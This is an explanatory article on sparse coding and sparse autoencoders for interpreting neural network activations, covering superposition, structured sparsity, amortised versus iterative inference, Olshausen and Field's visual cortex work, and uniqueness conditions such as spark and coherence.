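# What structured sparse coding offers the interpretation of neural networks

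## Neural network activations as sparse sums of directions

Sparse coding describes a signal as the sum of a few elements chosen from a large set. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience have studied it since the 1990s, when Olshausen and Field used it to model cells in the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers now apply it to the activations of language models to work out what the models compute internally. Most use the plain version, in which any few elements can combine. Older work on structured sparsity favors some combinations over others, and several groups returned to this approach in 2026.

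A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. An activation x has d coordinates, where 4,096 is a typical value of d. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the strength of the feature is the amount of that direction in x. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that network architecture also favors linear representation, because networks consist largely of linear maps and a neuron in the next layer can therefore detect a linearly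 represented feature in one step.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses when training produces a linear code. It considers a network that learns to classify inputs whose labels depend on hidden variables through a log-linear rule. Let r be the number of independent combinations of those variables that affect the labels. If the layer encoding them has at least r dimensions, every network that minimises the classification loss encodes those combinations linearly, at least in the part of the layer that affects its output. Below r dimensions, the best encoding is generically nonlinear. In a simulation with r = 8, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one at widths 2, 4 and 6, and both fitted almost perfectly at 8 and 10. The theorem covers only global minima, which training may not reach.

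### Superposition

If all feature directions were orthogonal, a d-dimensional layer could hold at most d features. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, an arrangement they called superposition. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. However, these directions can overlap, which causes interference, where a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

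In one experiment, small networks had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, they stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

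*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the gain in a smaller case. Two features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores only their difference. A positive difference means that the first feature is active, and a negative one means that the second is. This rule fails only when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, it recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout recovers half, however sparse the features are.

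Toy networks show that superposition can arise, but it is harder to demonstrate in a large trained model because nobody has a list of the model's true features. Many neurons in large models respond to several unrelated properties, but this is weak evidence by itself because it can also happen without superposition. For example, if two orthogonal feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features are not in superposition.

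### The model and the fitting problem

Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary. It has d rows and m columns, called atoms, and under superposition m is larger than d. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum of atoms:

x ≈ Dz

The vector z, called the code, has m coordinates, at most k of which are nonzero. The set of nonzero coordinates is its support. The "≈" accounts for noise and anything else the model leaves out.

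With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes typically reproduce the same x exactly, so reconstruction alone cannot single one out. Sparse coding adds a penalty Ω on the code. Given activations x₁, …, x_N, the general problem is

minimise over D and z₁, …, z_N: Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and each atom has length at most 1. Without that limit, one could make the atoms long and the coefficients tiny, and so evade any penalty on the size of the coefficients. The most direct choice of Ω is the number of nonzero coefficients, but finding the best code under it is computationally intractable in general. The usual substitute is the L1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a fixed D this gives the lasso, a standard method of statistics.

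A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for each code by a formula. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder matrix E and two bias vectors a and b give

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts E, D, a and b together to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations. Each coordinate of z is called a latent, whether or not it matches a feature.

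The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of a coefficient as well as for its presence, and so it pulls every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore use the TopK rule,

z = TopK(E(x − b))

which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses k directly instead of tuning λ. With this rule they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4. They also point out that a good score on reconstruction and sparsity guarantees little. An infinitely wide dictionary could place an atom at every possible activation and reconstruct everything with k = 1, and it would reveal no structure at all.

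The choice of encoder affects which features can be captured, as well as speed and accuracy. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can't capture a feature that no flat boundary separates from the rest.

### One activation with two codes

Take d = 2 and three atoms of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

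The activation x = (1.6, 0.8) is not a multiple of any single atom, so every exact code needs at least two. Two codes with nonnegative coefficients manage with exactly two:

x = 1.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂

x = 1 d₁ + 1 d₃

Suppose that d₁ stands for French text, d₂ for legal text and d₃ for text about money. The activation then fits French legal text and French text about money equally well. (If negative coefficients are allowed, d₂ and d₃ give a further code.)

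Both codes have the same number of active atoms, so counting them doesn't distinguish the codes. The L1 norm does, because the coefficients add up to 2.4 in the code with d₂ and to 2 in the code with d₃. But minimizing it would select d₃ even if the network had built the activation from d₁ and d₂, so the penalty gives a unique answer but no evidence that the answer is right. This ambiguity doesn't arise for activations that contain a single atom, because no two of the three atoms lie on one line.

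### Four questions about a learned dictionary

Claims that an SAE "finds the features" of a network conflate several questions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish the uniqueness of the code from the uniqueness of the dictionary, and add that a guarantee of either is only as useful as the optimisation procedure that achieves it.

Even when D is known exactly, the code may not be unique, as the example shows. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can also happen in an SAE with a perfectly stable dictionary. They constructed a dictionary for which any continuous sparse encoder that uses all the atoms can be replaced by another encoder that is equally accurate at reconstruction but uses a different set of atoms for some inputs.

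Without sparsity, the data cannot determine D, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹z reproduces the same activations as D with z. Sparsity excludes most choices of M, because M⁻¹z usually has many nonzero entries. It cannot exclude reordering or rescaling the atoms, so D can be unique only up to order, sign and scale. How much sparsity helps depends on the data. If every activation in the plane above contained one atom, the data would lie on three lines through the origin, which would reveal the atoms' directions. If every activation contained two, any two non-parallel directions would reproduce all of them just as sparsely, so the data might not identify the original three. Asking whether the data determine D also assumes that a true sparse dictionary generated them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) does not make this assumption and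 derives properties of optimal dictionaries for any data.

Even when the optimum is unique, a trained SAE can miss it. In the example, the correct coefficient for d₁ is the first coordinate of x when d₁ occurs with d₂, but the first coordinate minus 0.75 times the second when d₁ occurs with d₃. The encoder has one row of weights for d₁ and applies the same linear formula in both cases, so it cannot compute both coefficients correctly. The learned dictionary can also be wrong. In synthetic tests, Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered the codes almost perfectly by solving the lasso problem separately for each input with the true dictionary. The same solver did much worse with dictionaries learned by SAEs, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

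Theorems about sparse codes do not establish whether the network uses an atom, because they concern only the activations and not what later layers do with them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Identifying a direction is the third level, and showing that an intervention on it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway is the fifth. A suitable intervention changes the code from z to z′ and adds D(z′ − z) to the activation. This preserves the reconstruction error, whose removal could otherwise distort the result.

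Even a successful edit can give a wrong picture of how a network normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. They edit a direction that combines a component that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output with a component that affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping values along this direction transfers the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the model's answer through a pathway that the unedited network did not use.

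### Structured sparsity as a choice of Ω

The number of nonzero coefficients is the same for every support of a given size, which left a tie in the two-dimensional example. A structured penalty can be lower for some supports than for others of the same size. Suppose there is reason to believe that d₁ and d₂ belong together as a block, with d₃ on its own, and let Ω count active blocks. The penalty is then 1 for the code that uses d₁ and d₂, and 2 for the code that uses d₁ and d₃. If d₁ is grouped with d₃ instead, the two values swap. The penalty breaks the tie whether or not the grouping is right, so a wrong grouping selects a wrong code.

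Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, define structured sparsity as "sparsity with a prior over admissible supports". Its main families differ in the supports they favour:

- Group lasso sorts the atoms into blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole.
- Exclusive lasso makes the members of a group compete, so that few of them are active at once.
- Tree-structured sparsity arranges the atoms in a hierarchy and admits an atom only together with its parent.
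- Independent subspace analysis looks for small subspaces whose overall strengths vary independently, while the coordinates inside one subspace may depend on each other.
- Topographic ICA, a variant of independent component analysis, lays the atoms out on a map on which neighbours tend to be active together.

### How interpretability adopted the method

Elhage and colleagues had already noted the link between superposition and compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Later in 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture tested a simple one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on artificial activations built from twice as many random directions as there were dimensions. Somewhat to their surprise, the autoencoder recovered the directions. It did so with penalty strengths spanning almost a factor of ten and with dictionaries up to eight times the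 true size. On a small language model, the results looked so different from the artificial case that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

Work on small transformers, including a one-layer model at Anthropic, followed in 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. Many of the latents had recognisable meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's own computations.

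All of these SAEs treated each latent as a separate unit. In 2026 Fel and colleagues drew explicitly on the structured sparsity literature to build featurizers that select whole blocks of directions. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) combines an exclusive penalty, which discourages different regions of an image from using the same latents, with a group penalty, which encourages the patches within a region to share them.

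## Olshausen and Field's sparse coding and how a sparse autoencoder differs

Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, each respond to a small part of the visual field called the receptive field. A typical "simple cell" responds most strongly to an edge or bar of one orientation and width within its receptive field. By the mid-1990s, several groups had trained learning algorithms on photographs to find out whether the statistics of natural scenes explain this selectivity, but none had obtained a complete set of patterns that were each localised, oriented and tuned to one scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field reported such a set in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, using an algorithm designed only to reconstruct the image and keep the code sparse.

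### The 1996 experiment

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Most of the variance in such images comes from gradual changes in brightness, so even a blurry reconstruction would have a low squared error. They therefore multiplied the amplitude at each spatial frequency f by f·exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture. The factor f roughly evens out the variance across frequencies, which is called whitening. The exponential removes the finest detail, where the square pixel grid creates artefacts.

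They then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learned 192 atoms, each of which is itself a 16-by-16 pattern. With x as the patch, D as the dictionary and z as the code, the cost of one patch was

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ)

where σ is a scale constant and S(u) = log(1 + u²). Two other penalties, |u| and −exp(−u²), gave qualitatively similar results. The choice of |u| gives the lasso, except that D is learned too. Unlike the latents of a ReLU autoencoder, the coefficients could be negative.

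The atoms started as random noise and settled after about 4,000 updates, which used some 400,000 patches. By then the vast majority were small oriented stripes at different positions and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with roughly 1.5 and 2 for simple cells. The reconstruction error was 10 percent of the variance of the images. The coefficients also became sparser during training. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 with the random atoms to 20 with the learned ones. Inference under a sparsity penalty makes codes sparse whatever the dictionary, so a sparse code alone doesn't show that the atoms are good.

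Principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, gives a very different result on image patches. Its patterns spread over the whole patch, and most don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relation among many pixels at once.

Olshausen and Field tested whether the sparse coding algorithm turns any data into edges. They ran it on artificial images built from single pixels, gratings, or overlapping Gabor functions (striped patterns that fade out towards their borders). In each case the learned atoms matched the components used to build the images.

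The 1996 dictionary had only 192 atoms for patches of 256 pixels, but the filtering removes much of the variation in a patch. *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, by Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, later used the same kind of filtering and put the number of independent dimensions that remain at about 100. By that count, the 1996 dictionary was almost twice overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, made overcomplete dictionaries their main subject and asked what happens when atoms overlap and compete to represent the same input.

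### Inference and learning

The algorithm consists of two nested loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the best code of a single patch. It starts from some code and repeatedly changes each coefficient in proportion to

dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(zᵢ/σ)

The first term measures how well atom i matches the patch. The second subtracts the part of that match the current code accounts for, and the third pulls the coefficient towards zero. The first two terms together equal the match between the atom and the residual x − Dz, the part of the patch left over. In practice, Olshausen and Field used a faster descent method and stopped when the cost changed by less than 1 percent.

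The outer loop adjusts the dictionary. After every 100 patches it adds to D a small multiple of the average of

(x − Dz) zᵀ

so that each atom moves slightly towards the residuals of the patches in which it was active. The algorithm also adjusts the lengths of the atoms to keep the variance of all coefficients equal, which stops long atoms with tiny coefficients from evading the penalty.

Minimising the cost function gives the most probable code for the patch if the noise is Gaussian and each coefficient comes independently from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The penalty S is then the negative logarithm of that distribution. Summing S over the coefficients amounts to assuming that they are independent, and structured sparsity changes this assumption.

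### Explaining away

Two atoms from the earlier example show why the inner loop matters. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap with a dot product of 0.6, and consider two inputs:

- x = 2d₁ = (2, 0) matches d₁ with strength 2 and d₃ with strength 1.2.
- x = d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) matches d₁ with strength 0.6 and d₃ with strength 1.

Suppose an encoder computes these matches once and applies a threshold. The match with d₃ is 1.2 for the first input, where d₃ is absent, and 1 for the second, where it is present. Any threshold low enough to detect d₃ in the second input therefore also gives a false detection in the first.

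Iterative inference gets both right. Take the lasso cost ‖x − Dz‖² + 0.2‖z‖₁ with nonnegative coefficients and update one coefficient at a time. The best value of z₁ for a given z₃ is the match with d₁, minus 0.6 z₃, minus 0.1 for the penalty, or zero if that is negative. The rule for z₃ is the same with the roles exchanged. For the first input, z₁ becomes 1.9. The match of 1.2 with d₃ then falls to 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.9 = 0.06, which is less than the penalty, so z₃ stays at zero. The second input takes longer, because the first update gives d₁ a coefficient that it should not have:

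| Round | z₁ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 |

As z₃ grows, it accounts for more of the match with d₁, until nothing is left for d₁ to represent. Statisticians call this explaining away, because once one cause accounts for the evidence, there is less reason to infer another. The remaining error, 0.9 instead of 1, is shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty.

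The same competition takes place among atoms learned from photographs. Olshausen and colleagues found that large dictionaries contain both long ridges and round blobs. A blob overlaps strongly with any edge that runs through it, but its coefficient stays at zero when a ridge describes the edge better. An active blob therefore indicates something that ridges describe badly, possibly a corner or the end of a line. This competition makes the code a nonlinear function of the image, even though the reconstruction is linear. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists had measured in simple cells.

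### One pass instead of a search

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes each code in one pass, without an inner loop. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because it spreads the computation used in training over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes that a search could find.

The encoder is more flexible than the thresholded matches above because its weights need not equal the atoms. With only d₁ and d₃ in the plane, the row (0, 1.25) gives 0 on d₁ and 1 on d₃, so a trained encoder could separate them perfectly. Adding a third atom, d₂ = (0, 1), brings the difficulty back. For the d₃ latent to stay at zero whenever d₁ or d₂ occurs alone, however strongly, its weights must give zero or less on both. But d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so the same weights also give zero or less on d₃. A bias doesn't help, because one large enough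 to suppress false activations from strong inputs also suppresses weak occurrences of d₃. The lasso search can still identify single atoms, because representing d₃ by itself has an L1 norm of 1, while representing it by the other two has an L1 norm of 1.4.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this limit is general. When an overcomplete dictionary satisfies the conditions under which compressed sensing can recover every code with at most k active atoms, where k is at least 2, no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover all of these codes.

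Latent 1 must output the same value when atom 1 occurs alone and when it occurs with atom 2. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so its response to the pair is the sum of its responses to the two atoms. Atom 2 must therefore contribute exactly zero to latent 1, and the same holds for every other pair. The m-by-m matrix ED, which maps true codes to the encoder's responses, thus has nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is m. But the signal passes through a space of only d dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed d, which is smaller than m. This proof uses only the values of latents that should be active, so it still applies if TopK replaces ReLU.

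The theorem rules out perfect recovery but doesn't give the size of the error. An encoder could still do well on a restricted set of codes, such as those with very few active atoms at similar strengths. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the error on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. Their score was the average correlation between each true coefficient and its best-matching latent.

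In one test, they trained encoders directly on the correct codes, which removes any effect of a poor dictionary or objective. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard SAE encoder, and the gap was larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time. In a second test, they held the dictionary fixed at the true one and trained only for reconstruction. The encoder with a hidden layer again did better than the SAE, and refining the SAE's codes by a search on each input gave the best result. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding with iterative inference beat the SAE by about 10 percent on both codes and atoms.

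The results on a language model are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder, each with 16,896 latents, on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small. For each of 500 latents per encoder, they had GPT-4o write a description and use it to predict where the latent would be active. The encoder with a hidden layer reached a median score of 0.83. The standard SAE and an iterative encoder with 100 steps per batch both scored around 0.6.

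The iterative encoder's latents were not the most interpretable, as they should have been if better inference alone made latents more interpretable. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained it badly. It also had about 19 active latents, compared with the SAE's 36, and a larger reconstruction error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of inference from that of sparsity. They have no explanation for the hidden layer's success. A more powerful encoder could in principle compute a property of the text that the language model never uses, and researchers chose simple encoders partly to avoid that. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many layers of computation produce the activations, so there is no reason to expect a single linear map to recover the latents from them.

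In other experiments the encoder was not the main obstacle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that an exact solver does poorly with atoms learned by an SAE, so much of the fault lies in the dictionary. Fel and colleagues generated artificial activations as sums of points on curved, low-dimensional shapes. In a single pass, autoencoders that select whole blocks of atoms explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each component, against 99 percent for an oracle. A TopK SAE, also with a single pass, explained about 53 percent, so the wrong assumption about the data did far more damage than the lack of a search.

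### Learned iterative encoders

Between a single pass and a full search lies a network that performs a few steps of the search. A standard solver for the lasso repeats the update

z ← T(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

where η is a step size and T moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The same update can be written as

z ← T(Ex + Sz)

with E = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept a small fixed number of these steps and treated E, S and the thresholds as weights to train, so that the network came close to the optimal code much sooner than the original solver.

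If the search starts from z = 0, its first step is T(Ex). With nonnegative codes, this is a ReLU applied to a linear map plus a bias, which is the encoder of a standard SAE. We can therefore view an SAE as Gregor and LeCun's network stopped after one step. The matrix S first matters in the second step, where it makes atoms compete. Its entry for two different atoms is −η times their dot product, so an active atom suppresses others that overlap with it.

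According to Costa, Fel and colleagues' *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), later work proved that such networks can reduce the error by a constant factor with each layer, whereas classical solvers typically converge more slowly. Their encoder, based on the older method of matching pursuit, selects one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. The identifiable SAE of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello also computes its code in several steps.

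An example with a third dimension shows the benefit of subtraction. Let the new atom be d₄ = (0, 0, 1), which overlaps with neither d₁ nor d₃, and let x = 2d₁ + d₄. The matches of x with d₁, d₃ and d₄ are 2, 1.2 and 1, so a TopK rule with k = 2 applied to these matches selects d₁ and d₃ and misses d₄. If the encoder first selects d₁ and subtracts 2d₁ from x, only d₄ remains, so the match with d₃ drops to zero and the encoder selects d₄ next.

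The obstacle is the memory and compute required. For a dictionary with 16 million latents, S would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. An implementation can avoid storing S by applying D and Dᵀ in turn, but then every step takes about as much compute as a complete pass through an ordinary SAE.

### Comparing atoms with cells in visual cortex

The atoms' resemblance to simple cells suggested that V1 uses a sparse code. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, tested this in more detail by measuring receptive fields in macaque monkeys. Gabor functions described both the measured receptive fields and the learned atoms well. But sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) both predicted more stripes per receptive field than Ringach observed. Neither method produced a counterpart to a common type of cell that responds to a broad range of orientations.

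Rehn and Sommer (2007) traced the mismatch to the penalty. In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input…*, they limited the number of active units instead of their total activity. The model then learned a wider variety of shapes, including round blobs, and their distribution came close to that measured in cats and monkeys.

A larger dictionary has a similar effect. With 100 atoms, about one for each dimension left after filtering, Olshausen and colleagues found a single cluster of shapes, with a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and an orientation range of about 40 degrees. They then trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, and allowed 10, 5 or 1 percent of the coefficients to be active. The cluster broke up as they increased either the size or the sparsity. With 1,024 atoms and 1 percent active, there were three families: ridges, blobs and gratings. The sorting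 was partly a matter of judgement, since some atoms could pass for curved contours or for truncated blobs. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) again found new kinds of atoms as dictionaries approached ten times overcompleteness. The larger dictionaries described images with a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy, but improved denoising only modestly.

The atoms therefore depended on modeling choices as well as on natural images. The choice among the penalties that Olshausen and Field compared in 1996 made little difference, but a strict limit on the number of active units and the size of the dictionary both mattered. Preprocessing also mattered, because the number of dimensions that survive the filter determines how overcomplete a dictionary of a given size is. A better match with V1 after such adjustments could mean that the cortex limits the number of active cells, or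 that it has many more cells than inputs, or neither.

Models with other starting points also produce similar receptive fields, so similarity of shape cannot show which account is right. ICA, which looks for statistically independent components, is equivalent to sparse coding when there is no noise and the dictionary is not overcomplete. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012) starts from a rule for how synapses change with experience and adds a mechanism that adjusts for contrast. The resulting network also learned to represent natural images efficiently.

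Recordings of neural activity allow a more direct test. Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques that viewed natural scenes or a simulation of natural viewing. Stimulating the area around a cell's receptive field made the cell's responses more selective, made activity across the population sparser, and greatly reduced the correlations between cells. Competition like that described above would produce these effects, because the surroundings provide evidence for other explanations of the same edge.

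Responses can be sparse without having been optimised for sparseness. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) recorded responses to natural films in ferrets of different ages, and in rats both awake and under anaesthesia. If the cortex learned to maximise sparseness, responses should become sparser with visual experience, and anaesthesia should disrupt whatever process keeps them sparse. Instead, sparseness fell with experience and rose under anaesthesia. The developmental result is not decisive, since some sparse coding models that regulate the average activity of each cell also become less sparse as they learn. But it contradicted a prediction that had seemed to follow directly from the theory, a problem that the resemblance of the atoms to simple cells had not revealed.

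### From cells to latents

Plausible-looking atoms were thus weak evidence that the brain uses a sparse code, and in one respect plausible-looking latents are even weaker evidence that a neural network does. Olshausen and Field learned their atoms from photographs and compared them with cells whose responses they had not used in the fitting, so the resemblance was a successful prediction. Researchers fit an SAE to the same activations they want to explain, and they have no list of true features to compare its latents with.

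As in sparse coding, the modeller's choices influence what an SAE learns. Costa and colleagues trained several SAEs, each with 1,000 latents, on the same images of handwritten digits. The atoms of the ReLU version resembled whole digits, while those of the TopK version and two related designs resembled pen strokes. They also found that one-pass encoders tend to produce dictionaries whose atoms overlap little, because a single pass handles overlap badly. An interpreter who had only one of these dictionaries could easily mistake its atoms for the natural parts of a digit.

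*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) showed that assumptions built into the penalty have a similar effect in vision models, which compute one activation for each small patch of an image. The usual objective adds up a separate penalty for every patch, which amounts to assuming that patches are independent. Shuffling the patches would not change the loss. But in real activations, neighbouring patches predict each other better than random patches from the same image do. The latents of ordinary SAEs often miss parts of what they represent. For example, a latent for grass may be active on only some parts of a lawn.

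Mencattini and colleagues split each code into a smooth part, with a penalty on differences between neighbours, and a second part for local detail. On artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On activations of the vision model DINOv2, the latents covered whole regions more consistently but reconstructed fine detail somewhat less accurately. The holes therefore came at least partly from the method. Better inference would not remove every such artefact, because some follow from the objective alone. Dorrell (2026) derives several known oddities of SAEs this way in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, including the splitting of latents as width grows.

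Networks have a great advantage over the cortex as an object of study because a researcher can intervene on an atom in a language model and observe the output. None of the V1 studies above changed the activity of selected cells to see what the animal would then perceive. But a decomposition can be wrong even when an edit has the predicted effect.

Suppose a network represents French text by d₁ = (1, 0) and legal text by d₂ = (0, 1), and has no separate feature for the combination. An SAE trained on a corpus with many French contracts might learn d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) as an atom. Its latent would be active on French legal text, and a researcher would label it "French legal text". Adding 5d₃ to an activation is the same as adding 3d₁ and 4d₂, so the output would become more French and more legal, as the researcher would expect. Both the examples and the intervention would suggest that the network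 has a separate feature for French legal text, even though it doesn't.

The researcher can expose the error with a more specific experiment: add 3d₁ and 4d₂ separately, check that one changes only the language and the other only the legal content, then compare these effects with the effect of adding both. If later layers process French legal text as a separate feature, adding both should have an effect that neither has alone, such as producing terms specific to French law.

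## When a known dictionary allows only one sparse code

Even a researcher who knows a network's true dictionary D exactly may find several codes that fit an activation equally well, as in the example with three atoms in the plane. Some classical theorems give conditions under which no other code of the same sparsity fits the activation. Others bound how much a small error in the activation can change the code, or give conditions under which a practical method such as the lasso selects the right atoms. To see how much these results guarantee in practice, take d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40, the size of the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model.

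### Spark

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes z and z′, each with at most k active atoms, reproduce the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. The atoms that appear in either code are therefore linearly dependent, and there are at most 2k of them, which is impossible if the spark exceeds 2k. Conversely, if some set of 2k or fewer atoms is dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for the same activation. Every code with at most k active atoms is therefore unique exactly when k < spark/2. In *Greed is Good* (2004), Tropp credits this theorem to Donoho and Elad, who introduced the term "spark" in 2003, and to Gribonval and Nielsen.

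The three atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent. The theorem therefore covers only k = 1, but the activation with two codes in the earlier example had k = 2.

In d dimensions, the spark is at most d + 1. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. A generic dictionary in 768 dimensions therefore has a spark of 769, so every code with up to 384 active atoms is unique. That is almost ten times the 40 that the SAE uses. But nobody can confirm the spark of a particular trained dictionary this large, because computing it requires searching through subsets of atoms.

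### Coherence

Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, written μ. For any p atoms of length 1, the p-by-p matrix of their dot products has ones on the diagonal and entries of at most μ elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ < 1, the diagonal outweighs the rest of each row, which makes the matrix invertible and the atoms independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

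k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Tropp proved that two practical methods find the code under the same condition. One is L1 minimisation, which chooses the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. The other is orthogonal matching pursuit, a form of matching pursuit that refits all the coefficients after each selection.

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, μ cannot be arbitrarily small. The Welch bound is

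μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on the coherence μ is 0.0325, so the coherence theorem covers at most 15 active atoms. Covering 40 would require μ below 1/79, or about 0.0127, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms in fewer than about 2,470 dimensions. Most dictionaries have a higher coherence than the bound. If the 4,096 atoms are random directions in 768 dimensions, the coherence is about 0.19, and the theorem covers only three active atoms.

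Coherence gives a much weaker result than spark because it depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that when a dictionary is substantially overcomplete, the coherence theorem never guarantees uniqueness for many more than √d/2 active atoms, whereas the spark theorem can guarantee it for up to d/2. Tropp's cumulative coherence, a compromise between the two, is the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others. If one pair of atoms has a cosine of 0.3 and no other pair exceeds 0.01, coherence guarantees uniqueness for up to 2 active atoms and cumulative coherence for up to 21.

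### Codes that the worst case leaves out

A dictionary that fails the coherence condition may still have unique codes, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The spark condition is necessary for every code to be unique, but almost all codes can be unique without it. In three dimensions, for example, a generic dictionary has a spark of 4, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. When k = 2, each pair of atoms spans a plane, and the planes of two separate pairs cross in a line. An activation on that line has two codes, but almost all activations in either plane lie off the line and have only one.

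Tropp (2010) generalises this argument in *The Sparsity Gap*. When the coefficients on a support S are drawn from a continuous distribution, another support T has a positive probability of reproducing the activation only if T has at least as many atoms as the rank of S and T combined. If the spark is 769 and a code uses k ≤ 767 atoms, then with probability one no other code with k or fewer atoms produces the same activation.

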